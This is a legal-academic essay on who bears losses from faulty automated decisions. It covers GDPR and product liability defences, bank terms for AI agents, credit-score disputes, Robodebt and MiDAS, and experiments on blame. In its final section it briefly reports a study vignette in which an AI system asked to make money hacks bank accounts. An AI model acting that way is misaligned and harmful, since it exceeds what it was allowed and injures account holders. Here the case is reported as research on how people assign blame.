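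The CJEU has ruled out compensation entirely only for extreme conduct. In *Brillen Rottler*, it held that a claimant gets no compensation if her own conduct was the determining cause of the damage, and gave the example of someone who hands over data to create the conditions for a claim. Taylor Wessing's *Targeted delineation of the right of access* (2026) describes this break in causation as a central defence for controllers.

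The scoring company might argue that Ana's inaction became the determining cause of every payment after month 6, but that reads the ruling too broadly. The false default still kept her in the expensive loan, and she did nothing to cause the error or the refusal. The ruling concerned people who deliberately set up a claim. It does not establish that ordinary carelessness defeats a claim, or how much a court may reduce the award when carelessness and a breach both contributed.

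### The patient who was told to report new symptoms

The European Union's product liability directive is more explicit. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if both the defect and the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

Developers will probably cite that example against people who ignore explanations, and the comparison works in some cases. Suppose the developer of an app that calculates insulin doses sends users an update with a clear warning that the old version can recommend too much. A user who dismisses the warning for six weeks and then takes an overdose may well be at fault.

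Acting on most explanations of automated decisions requires much more of people than installing an update, which takes a minute and removes the defect. After receiving her letter, Ana still has to recognise the mistake, persuade a company to correct it and then apply for another loan. The patient in Case B could not have repaired the triage software at all.

The patient can still be at fault for their own conduct in the waiting room. Suppose a nurse says, "You are low on the list because you have no chest pain. Tell me immediately if that changes." The patient develops chest pain an hour later but says nothing for two hours because the nurse looks busy. If the software was defective and the court puts 25 per cent of the fault on the patient, an award of 40,000 euros falls to 30,000.

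The nurse's explanation strengthens the case against the patient because it told the patient why chest pain matters. A notice on the wall asking people to "report any changes" would be much weaker evidence. The court would also have to consider the patient's condition. Severe pain, confusion and fear are common in an emergency department, and someone struggling to breathe may be unable to attract a nurse's attention.

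The developer must also show that speaking up would have prevented or reduced the injury. If the injury was already unavoidable when the chest pain started, the patient's silence did not contribute to it.

If the patient were a child and a parent ignored the request, the developer would still owe the full amount under the directive's wording. Article 13(2) covers the fault of the injured person and of anyone "for whom the injured person is responsible". A child is not responsible for a parent, so the parent would be a third party. The developer might then try to recover some of the money from the parent under national law.

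If the patient sued the hospital for negligence, courts in much of Europe could reduce the damages by the same 25 per cent. In the few American states that keep contributory negligence, the patient's silence would normally bar the claim.

An explanation that arrives a month after the injury cannot make the patient responsible for causing it, but it could affect who bears later losses. Suppose the hospital's letter explains that nobody tested for heart damage and urges the patient to see a specialist. If the patient ignores this advice for a year and needs an extra 5,000 euros of treatment as a result, the hospital could reasonably refuse to pay for the extra treatment.

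### Consent to the decision and acceptance of the risk

If the bank relied on Ana's explicit consent under Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR, it might argue that she accepted the consequences by ticking the box.

Ana's consent to having software assess her file makes the automated decision lawful, but it does not cover the use of another person's debt or waive her right to compensation for other breaches. The bank must still offer human review and explain the refusal, and the scoring company must still keep accurate records.

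*Brillen Rottler* fits this view. The claimant consented to the processing of his data when he subscribed to the newsletter, but the Court did not treat that consent as giving up his right to compensation. His claim could instead fail because of his purpose in handing over the data.

Consent can still reduce what Ana recovers by removing one of her possible claims. The awards against SCHUFA in Bamberg and Bayreuth depended on the lack of a valid exception to Article 22, so valid explicit consent would defeat a similar claim. The scoring company would normally need consent to its own automated decision, so a consent box about the bank's software would not protect it.

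Assumption of risk is a broader defence, but it applies only if the claimant knew about a particular danger and freely accepted it. An explanation given after a decision cannot meet this test, because the claimant learns of the risk too late to accept it. A notice given beforehand comes closer. A hospital might tell patients that its software sometimes gives people too low a priority, but someone who needs urgent treatment has no real choice about staying.

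In English law, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a consumer does not accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a term or notice that excludes a business's liability for negligence. A bank that wants to end a dispute would do better to explain the error to Ana and then offer her a settlement. If she understands the offer and accepts 2,000 euros in full payment, she has probably given up her claim to the other 1,000.

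### When the explanation starts the clock

An explanation may harm a person's claim more by starting the time limit for suing than by leading to a finding that they were at fault. Under Article 16 of the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable.

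Suppose the delay injures the patient in January 2028. In March the hospital explains the ranking and names the developer of the software. In June an independent doctor says that the patient's other symptoms called for immediate treatment and that the software should have detected this. The developer would argue that the three years began in March, while the patient would argue for June. If the patient sues in April 2031, they can recover any of the 40,000 euros only if the three years began in June.

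June is the better answer if the March letter only listed the measurements and the resulting rank, because someone without medical training could not have seen from those figures that the software was defective. March would be more convincing if the letter stated that the software had a known problem with such patients.

The time limit for suing would still run if the patient ignored the letter. If the letter made the defect obvious, the patient should reasonably have known about it, even without opening the envelope. A developer therefore has a reason to want clear explanations sent early, since these limit how long it can be sued and vague ones will not help much.

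Without an explanation, the patient might have longer to sue, but the directive generally bars claims ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The extra time also does little for someone who does not know whom to sue or why. The explanation that starts the three-year period often also supplies the evidence for the claim.

National law sets the time limit for claims under the GDPR. In Germany the usual period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned the essential facts, or would have learned them without gross negligence. If Ana receives a clear explanation in December 2027, she has until the end of 2030 to bring a claim. If the explanation arrives a month later, and she could not have learned the facts earlier, she has until the end of 2031.

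Ana could run out of time sooner under the American rules. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer must sue within two years of discovering the violation and no more than five years after it happened. If Ana learned in month 4 that the agency's careless procedures had put the default in her file, her two years would end in month 28, before she had made her last payment. If she waited until the loan ended to sue, she would lose her whole claim, even if a court thought she had behaved reasonably.

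### Decisions by public bodies

The person affected may also have to appeal or use another legal remedy, especially when a public authority made the decision. The leading EU case is *Brasserie du Pêcheur*, a 1996 judgment (available free on BAILII). A French brewery claimed that German beer rules had unlawfully kept its products out of Germany, and Spanish-controlled fishing companies brought a related claim against the United Kingdom.

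The CJEU held that member states must compensate people for sufficiently serious breaches of EU law that cause them loss. When calculating the award, a national court may consider whether the injured person showed reasonable diligence in limiting the loss, and in particular whether they used all available legal remedies in time. The Court described the duty to limit one's loss as a general principle common to the member states' legal systems. It also said that national rules must not make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

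In a hypothetical case, a city's software wrongly stops a father's housing benefit of 250 euros a month, in breach of EU law. The letter gives the exact reason, an income that belongs to someone with the same name, and tells him how to appeal. He waits eight months and loses 2,000 euros. If a prompt appeal would have restored the payments after three months, he would have lost 750 euros anyway, and a court might refuse to compensate him for the other 1,250.

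The explanation matters a great deal here because if the city had written only that he "no longer qualifies", he might reasonably have believed it. The Court's reference to all available remedies should not mean that he had to pursue every appeal, however expensive or hopeless. In a 2009 case about Danish pork exports, the CJEU said that people need not use remedies that are excessively difficult or that nobody could reasonably expect them to use.

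Under German administrative law, if someone misses the deadline to challenge a decision because the authority left out reasons it was required to give, the law does not treat the missed deadline as that person's fault. The same approach would make sense for private companies. A bank that fails to explain a refusal properly should not be able to rely on the applicant's failure to challenge it.

### Contracts that leave an AI agent's losses with the customer

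A contract can make a customer bear a loss even if nobody was careless. Several large American banks have recently written such terms for AI agents that handle tasks such as paying bills. According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the bank's online banking agreement has treated an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer since 24 November 2026. Under the agreement, customers use agents at their own risk and are solely responsible for monitoring them.

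JPMorgan's 13 October warning covers customers who give an agent their login details, according to ActuIA. Citi and Bank of America have issued similar warnings about liability (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the banks are tightening these terms while building their own AI assistants.

The banks have a fair argument. The customer chose the agent and gave it access, and the bank may know nothing about how it works. If the agent misreads an invoice for $90 and pays $900, the customer was better placed than the bank to set a spending limit.

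These terms may not always hold. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, and consumers cannot waive that protection. But it generally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. Congress wrote this exclusion for people, and a court may have to decide whether it covers software. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

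Ana's position is different because she did not choose the bank's scoring software or give it any instructions. She has no contract with the scoring company, so the company cannot use one to limit what it owes her. Her bank could try to add a term requiring customers to report any error within 30 days of an explanation or bear the loss themselves. European courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms in consumer contracts, and this one would be hard to defend if it applied even when the explanation was too vague to reveal the error.

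Both issues could arise if Ana let an AI agent handle her correspondence and it filed away the bank's letter without alerting her. A clause like Wells Fargo's would probably not settle whether she should have known about the default, because it concerns instructions and transactions that an agent submits. A court would have to decide whether she could reasonably rely on the agent to read her post.

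## The work the right leaves to the person affected

Even if Ana did nothing careless, she may have to do most of the work of recovering the 3,000 euros she lost on the expensive loan. Suppose the letters, the correction and a lawsuit take her 40 hours over two years. If she wins, she gets the money back, but courts rarely compensate claimants for the hours they spend on their own letters. If she gives up after ten hours, she loses those hours as well as the 3,000 euros.

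### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2017) warned in *Slave to the Algorithm* that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people would appear to have a remedy because they could ask for reasons, but most could not do anything useful with the answer.

Edwards and Veale compared this with consent to data collection. A website shows visitors a long privacy policy that hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate, but the company treats a ticked box as permission. Edwards and Veale thought explanations could become a similar formality, and in one respect a worse one, because even an expert with plenty of time might learn too little from the explanation to act on it.

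Their main reason was that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, added that ordinary requests for personal data already take enormous persistence. In their view, the people who use such requests effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its data. Legal aid is often unavailable to people who need help, and data protection authorities are often short of staff and technical knowledge.

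They also argued that one person's explanation cannot reveal a pattern of discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men with equally good payment records. A woman who asks why it refused her may receive an accurate list of the factors that lowered her score, but that list will not show her the difference in refusal rates. The same is true of the explanations the lender gives to other applicants.

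Edwards and Veale therefore wanted more effort put into preventing bad decisions. The GDPR already requires a company to assess the risks before it starts high-risk processing, and to consult the data protection authority if serious risks remain. Edwards and Veale also proposed secure facilities where outside experts could examine models and data. They were more cautious about certification, because a body paid by the companies it certifies has little reason to punish them. For harm that still occurs, they favoured letting organisations bring complaints without a request from an affected person. Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows countries to permit this but does not require it.

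They did not want to abolish individual rights, which they thought deserved "a firm place in the toolbox". Their argument about time and expertise is convincing, but they gave no figures for who makes access requests or how often the requests succeed. They were also writing before the GDPR applied, and disputes since then give a better idea of how much work is involved.

### From a refusal to a remedy

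The affected person first has to notice that software made a decision. An Austrian consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed his application and then rejected it within about a minute, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The speed suggested that no human had looked at the application. The supplier had relied on a score from KSV1870, a credit agency, without telling him. When he looked for someone to review the case, the agency and its customers seemed to pass responsibility for individual reviews back and forth, according to noyb's *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*.

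The privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on his behalf. About a year later the authority found the scoring unlawful, told both companies to explain their decisions and barred KSV1870 from scoring him automatically without his consent. noyb (2025) expected the companies to appeal. He needed about a year and free expert help to challenge a decision that took a minute, and his success was still not final.

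A customer who does not notice a refusal is in a weaker position. A shopper offered only card payment may not realise that anyone has made a decision about him. In April 2019 a mail-order company that could automatically withhold payment by invoice or instalments from customers with poor scores looked up a man's score at a credit agency. Two years later the man asked the agency for his data and the logic behind the score. The data protection authority held in January 2022 that the agency had wrongly failed to explain the logic, and a court agreed in November 2025.

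In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that any company made a specific decision about him based on the score. The mere possibility of such a decision was not enough. This reading fits the GDPR, which ties the right to an actual automated decision. But it leaves the man in a difficult position, because the retailer and the agency have the records that would show whether such a decision was made.

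His lawyer, Robert Haupt, has also won cases for other people against credit agencies. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), Haupt warned that claimants in such proceedings "must be prepared for a long haul".

A mobile operator refused CK a contract for 10 euros a month. She easily showed that there was a decision, but she had to return to court to enforce the ruling in her favour. The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, and the answers took three years. By then, 64 months had passed since the Austrian ruling. The contract would have cost her 640 euros over that time, which would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's work.

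The expert's advice in her case supports Edwards and Veale's point about expertise, because few phone customers could use the material the expert thought she needed. According to the opinion of the CJEU's Advocate General, that material included the scoring formula and at least 25 comparable profiles of other people.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) suspended another person's complaint until the CJEU had ruled in CK's case. A separate complaint about a credit score began in December 2018 and ended in May 2025, when a court ordered a proper explanation. The credit agency had denied making any automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

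| Dispute | Starting point | Later stage | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK's phone contract | Austrian court rules for her, October 2019 | CJEU explains what the company owes her, February 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
| Credit score complaint | Complaint, December 2018 | Court orders a proper explanation, May 2025 | 6 years 5 months |
| Mail-order customer | Request for data, April 2021 | Highest court overturns the ruling for him, June 2026 | 5 years 2 months |
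| Energy customer | Complaint, about September 2024 | Authority orders explanations, September 2025 | About 1 year |

These cases are not typical. A company that answers properly within a month leaves no court record, and nobody knows how many people gave up before they reached an authority. The table shows how long a request can take when a company resists it. Ana's loan lasts 30 months, and three of these four disputes took longer than that.

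### The drivers who sued Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had more support than CK. They had a trade union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, and an organisation called Worker Info Exchange that specialises in obtaining workers' data. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

Some drivers wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts. Others asked how the companies allocated journeys and set pay. The answers could also help with a different legal claim. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that drivers argued they were employees because of how much the software controlled their work. Employees generally have more rights than self-employed drivers, so winning that claim could be worth much more to them than the information itself.

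The first judgments, in March 2021, went largely against the drivers. Their representatives objected that the court had made workers show that an automated decision had affected them before they could demand transparency about it, and expected them to specify more exactly which data they wanted (DP Tribune's *Dutch court rejects Uber drivers’ ‘robo*). The mail-order customer in Austria later faced the same difficulty.

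The drivers did better on appeal. Uber had accused one group of fraud and deactivated their accounts without personal contact, costing them significant income (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and the company's profiles of their earnings, among other things (WageIndicator). In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal recognised the drivers' right to meaningful information about automated systems for matching drivers with passengers, detecting fraud and setting prices (IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*). It also held that the companies could not use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining these systems' decisions (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

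Uber did not give two of the drivers, from the United Kingdom and Portugal, the explanation the court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* notes that the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, by the union ADCU, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

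A daily penalty shifts the burden of delay from the person affected to the company. While CK was trying to enforce her ruling, each extra month was a burden on her and cost the credit agency little. Under a daily penalty, Uber owed the drivers about 120,000 euros for each extra month it stayed silent.

Public enforcement took longer. The Dutch authority did not fine Uber over the deactivations until August 2026, so a driver who lost his account in 2018 waited eight years for an official finding. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine was the second-largest under European privacy law. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that Uber had deactivated drivers "without warning".

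### When people treat an explanation as advice

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, but many people will read it as advice. If a bank writes, "Earn 5,000 euros more and you will qualify," the applicant may spend a year working towards that goal. But the bank has only described how its model would have treated a higher income in her file, so she may reach the goal and still not get the loan.

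*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines the assumptions behind explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. One is that a person can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 35,000 euros and tells her it would have accepted her at 40,000. She takes a new job at that salary, but the bank's model also counts how long she has worked for her employer, which has fallen from six years to zero, and the bank refuses her again. Its statement was accurate for someone with the higher salary and six years' service, but she could not get the higher salary without leaving her job.

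Nobody can act on an explanation such as "you would have qualified if you were ten years older". The bank could restrict its advice to features that people can usually change, such as income and debt, but then it might leave out the main reason for the refusal. Someone who cares for a sick parent may also be unable to earn more. To give her useful advice, the bank would need to ask about her family, health and plans, so a right meant to protect her from intrusive data processing could give the bank a reason to collect more data.

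Barocas and colleagues also worried about the power this gives the company. The same applicant might have qualified with 5,000 euros more income, a loan 8,000 euros smaller or a longer repayment period. The bank could mention only the longer period, which earns it more interest, and its explanation would still be accurate.

Advice can also go out of date because companies update their models. If the bank raises its minimum income from 40,000 to 42,000 euros while the applicant is working towards 40,000, reaching that figure will no longer qualify her for the loan. In *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), Fonseca and colleagues simulated many people following such advice at once. They found that it stayed reliable only under a small set of conditions, partly because applicants compete with one another. If 100 people reach the advised score and the bank has money for only 50 more loans,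 half of them will be refused despite following the advice. Because the study was a simulation, it does not show how often this happens with real lenders.

These failures can leave the applicant with a loss that nobody else has to pay. A bank that misread its own software may be liable for careless advice, as in the example where Ana repaid her car loan early. But if the bank described its model correctly and later had a good reason to change it, she would struggle to show that anyone was careless. Unless the bank promises to honour the target for, say, a year, she bears the risk that it will change its model.

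Advice can also lead someone to pay for another person's mistake. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have passed without an unpaid phone bill of 412 euros, which she does not in fact owe. Disputing the bill might take months, and each month on the expensive loan costs her 100 euros, so paying the bill could look cheaper. But paying might not work, since credit agencies often keep a record of a default after the debtor has paid. The explanation is most useful to her if the bank also tells her how to dispute the entry.

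### Half a century of credit disputes

The United States has asked people to find and correct the data behind decisions about them for longer than any other country. Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has let them see their credit files and dispute mistakes.

In the best-known study of these files, which the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in December 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three main agencies. They found that 26 per cent had at least one potentially important error in their reports, and 21 per cent obtained a correction after disputing it. The correction changed a credit score for 13 per cent, and for about 5 per cent the score rose enough that they would probably pay less for credit. The work was worthwhile for this last group, but people generally could not know beforehand whether they were in it.

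In 2015 the Commission published a follow-up study of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 84 still believed their reports contained a mistake, and 42 of the 84 planned to give up. Some of them may have been wrong. But they had received more help than an ordinary consumer gets, so the share of people who abandon a valid complaint without help could well be higher.

Both studies are old, and the agencies have changed some of their procedures since. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that in 2011 the three agencies received about 8 million contacts from consumers disputing something in their files. The agencies forwarded most disputes to whoever had supplied the data, usually as a short code with few supporting documents, so consumers who had gathered evidence could not assume that the supplier would see it.

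In American law, some liability depends on the affected person doing this work. A company that supplies data to credit agencies, such as a phone company, must not report information it knows is false, but only public officials can enforce that duty. A consumer can sue the supplier only if it fails to investigate properly after a credit agency has notified it of her dispute. Complaining straight to the supplier does not give her this right to sue.

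Suppose Ana lives in the United States. She discovers the default in month 4 and calls the phone company, where a clerk promises to correct it, but nothing happens. In month 10 she learns that she should have complained to the credit agency. The agency notifies the phone company, and both normally have 30 days to investigate. If the phone company then confirms the false debt without checking its records, she can sue it under the Act. But she has paid an extra 600 dollars in the meantime, and the Act gives her no claim against the phone company for that money. The Act's immunity clause and its restrictions on state claims will probably rule out a negligence claim as well.

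A phone company reports on millions of customers and cannot know about every mistake, so the rule requires a dispute to give it fair warning before anyone can sue. This is reasonable if a stranger used a stolen identity that looked genuine. It is harder to justify if the company confused two of its own customers with different dates of birth, because it already had the information to avoid the error.

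This differs from reducing Ana's award for carelessness. Even if she acted reasonably, she could not sue over those first six months because she contacted the wrong company. The GDPR has no such rule, so the European Ana can claim from the date of the loss without first filing a dispute.

### Two governments that made people disprove the computer

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

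Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, 26,000 in total, and correctly claimed benefits during the other half, when she had no work. Averaged over the year, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden that amount each fortnight while she was unemployed, although everything she reported was true.

The government asked people to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, but some former employers had closed or no longer had the records. If people could not explain the difference, the government relied on the average. Debt collectors could pursue people who did nothing.

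When Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million from some 381,000 of them, or roughly 1,970 dollars each. The settlement added 112 million dollars in compensation to the refunds. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million to settle further claims.

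Michigan's unemployment agency ran a similar system called MiDAS, which made fraud findings without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. It could also spread a person's earnings over weeks in which they had not worked. When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire that gave few details of what they had supposedly done but asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud.

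Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency sent it to online accounts they had stopped using. They could have to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving 2,000 dollars could owe 10,000 dollars before interest.

The state's own review found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings made with some human involvement. That is about 44,000 wrong findings in total. Human involvement evidently helped, but a 44 per cent error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

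In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state, which had decided to use the software in this way, agreed to pay 20 million dollars in a settlement that a court approved in 2024.

Better explanations could have reduced the damage in both places. If the Australian government had written, "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed you earned the same every fortnight," many people would have recognised the mistake at once, and lawyers might have challenged the method sooner. In Michigan, people could have answered a clear statement of the alleged false report much more easily than a question about their intentions.

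But an explanation alone would not have been enough. The Australian woman could have understood the calculation and still lacked the payslips to disprove it. The Michigan claimant with an abandoned account would not have seen even a good explanation. If each government had been required to prove every debt from actual earnings records before collecting it, most of the false debts would have failed, even without explaining anything, because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

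The reversed burden of proof therefore did most of the harm, and poor explanations made it harder to resist. The government treated people's silence as evidence against them, even when they had done nothing wrong. A right to an explanation does not prevent this by itself. A government could comply by sending a detailed letter, then give the recipient 21 days to prove it wrong. People need a rule that requires the government to prove its claim whether or not they reply.

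Private companies can produce a similar result without changing any rule of evidence. The scoring company does not have to prove that the phone debt is Ana's before it lowers her score. She pays more for her loan from the first month, and the company can wait for her to object.

### What individual requests can do for other people

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies to the transparency fallacy. She argues that people have a basic interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests within institutions that have power over them. A welfare recipient who knows the rules can plan her life around them, and one who knows how an official applied them can point out a mistake. On this view, taking away the right because it is hard to use would leave her with even less power.

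Robodebt is a good example of the problem Vredenburgh describes, since people could hardly object to an averaging method they did not know about. Her argument also shows that a right to an explanation lets a person advocate for herself only if somebody is obliged to listen and has the authority to change the result. Edwards and Veale would probably agree with much of this, because they objected to relying on the right alone.

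The legal scholar Margot Kaminski replies differently in *Binary Governance* (2019), arguing that the GDPR combines individual rights with wider oversight of companies, and that each supports the other. A complaint from one person can alert an authority to a practice that affects thousands, and the authority can obtain records that no individual would get.

CK's dispute supports Kaminski's argument. Persisting made little financial sense for a single customer, but the ruling applies throughout the EU, and within three months an Austrian court used it to order an explanation for someone else. The Dutch investigation of Uber likewise began with 171 drivers in France. The benefits went largely to people who had done none of the work, but a system that depends on people like CK will often have to wait for one to come forward.

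Organisations can help people share the work. Edwards and Veale doubted that overburdened individuals would manage to coordinate their requests, but noyb has since collected the scores that the Austrian credit agency CRIF gave to more than 28,000 people. According to noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, it planned to have a professor of financial mathematics help compare the scores with people's actual finances. Thousands of scores might show whether a scoring system works, which one person's score cannot do. People who volunteer for such a project may have unusual finances or particular reasons to complain, and the comparison will need to account for that.

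In June 2026 noyb also asked a court to stop CRIF's data collection and scoring. According to noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, CRIF has no financial information about roughly 90 per cent of the people in its database and scores them by age, gender and address. CRIF has told its business customers that its services fully meet data protection requirements. In separate cases, the Austrian Supreme Court has since held that credit agencies must not collect data that address publishers hold for marketing.

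A second lawsuit is meant to obtain compensation, which noyb expects to be around 500 euros a person. Each participant has to register, but noyb runs the case and bears the costs. If the claim succeeds, a fee of 39 euros is deducted from each participant's compensation, which would leave about 461 euros. The first lawsuit also stops the time limit on people's claims from running, so the claims do not expire while they wait. noyb expects several rounds of appeals over whether the collective claim is admissible before any court considers compensation.

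This arrangement suits someone who has lost control of her data and would never sue for 500 euros by herself. It suits Ana less well, because a particular false entry cost her 3,000 euros and a standard payment to everyone in the database would not cover that. She would still need to gather her own evidence, though she could benefit from any ruling that the agency's methods were unlawful.

The drivers have taken a similar route. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international foundation filed a collective claim in Amsterdam over the software that Uber uses to set pay and allocate work. The allegations, which Uber categorically rejects, include unlawful automated decisions and the unlawful use of drivers' past data to train the system (MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026)). The claim covers drivers in seven countries, and those in the United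 Kingdom put their loss at 5,300 pounds a year (TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*). The claim could be worth billions of euros (Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

Litigation Finance Insider reports that a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case. Funders usually take a share of the money if a claim succeeds, so the drivers would give up part of their compensation in return for not financing the lawsuit themselves. Funders also choose cases with large potential awards, so a hundred thousand drivers with the same complaint about their pay can attract a funder, but a single borrower with somebody else's phone bill on her file probably cannot.

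## Whether explanations change whom people blame

People who hear that a company told Ana exactly why it refused her may feel she should have fixed the problem, even if no court would reduce her compensation. If explanations regularly produce that reaction, they could protect companies without any change in the law.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations could change whom people blame. They may make it harder to trace responsibility back to the people who build and use a system, which is the opposite of what supporters of explainable AI hope. The argument is based on philosophy and existing studies, not on a new experiment.

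### The argument

Supporters of counterfactual explanations say that these post-hoc explanations help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Someone who has received one therefore seems to others to understand the system and have some control over it. Lima and colleagues think this impression is mostly false. For example, a bank that tells an applicant she has too little collateral has not given her a way to get more.

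People tend to hold responsible whoever seems to be in control. The article draws on a philosophical account in which one condition for meaningful human control of a system is that someone understands its abilities and its effects on the world. An explanation can make the affected person seem to have that understanding.

Developers also choose what an explanation contains. They could emphasise what the affected person might have done differently and leave out their own design choices. The shift in blame could happen even if developers didn't intend it, but a developer that wanted to escape responsibility could make it worse.

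Whom the public blames may affect the law. Lima and colleagues point out that public fears influenced the regulation of genetically modified organisms, and that lawmakers may face a backlash if they ignore what people expect. If the public came to blame the people affected by automated decisions, the law might eventually hold developers less responsible.

The article also claims that a system that states reasons may look like something people can blame, because blame, according to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is a response to the reasons on which someone acted. Such a system may also seem more capable and more intentional than one that gives no reasons. If people blame the system, they could overlook the developer's part in the decision.

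### Experiments that varied the explanation

Three of the four authors, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, tested some of these ideas a year later in three experiments with 1,153 participants in the United States (*Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023).

In the hiring experiment, participants read about Taylor, a software developer whom an AI system had rejected for a job. One group read no explanation, another read that the system had rejected her because she lacked experience, and the third read that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

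The other two experiments closely resemble Case B. A hospital's system classified Taylor as non-critical although she had symptoms of a heart attack. After eight hours, she either received medication or had died without proper care. The final experiment added kidney failure as a second illness and race as a second discriminatory reason.

When Lima and colleagues combined the results, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the deployer. A discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer and, to a smaller extent, the deployer. The table gives the share of the variation in blame associated with the type of explanation, excluding variation explained by the experiment's other factors.

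| Experiment | Participants | Blame of developer | Blame of deployer | Blame of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 209 | 17% | 8% | No significant effect |
| Triage, heart attack | 406 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Triage, heart attack or kidney failure | 538 | 7% | 1% | No significant effect |

Whether Taylor died had more effect than the explanation on how much participants blamed the hospital. It accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in that blame.

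These results are evidence against the idea that merely providing an explanation shields a developer from blame, and against the hope that explanations would direct blame towards the people behind a system. However, the explanations were short texts about a stranger, and the hiring experiment had too few participants to detect a small effect reliably. The final experiment was more sensitive, with an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect that accounted for 2 per cent of the variation.

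The results support the worry that developers can exploit their control over explanations. When a system rejects women, people blame the developer more if the explanation discloses this, but not if it mentions only experience. A false reason would break the GDPR, while a true but incomplete one is harder to detect.

### Whether blame of the system hides the developer

People readily blame software even when it gives no explanation. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money and the system hacked bank accounts to do it. Participants judged the system more severely than the user.

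It is less clear that giving reasons adds to this blame. In the experiments with Taylor, even an openly sexist reason barely changed how much participants blamed the system. Their ratings depended far more on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found a small effect in the opposite direction. They asked 410 people to decide from photographs which mushrooms were safe to eat, with help from an AI app. For about half of them, the app also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced it and showed similar pictures. Participants then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a poisonous mushroom. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (an average of 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.15 for the others), a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. They did not blame themselves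 significantly more.

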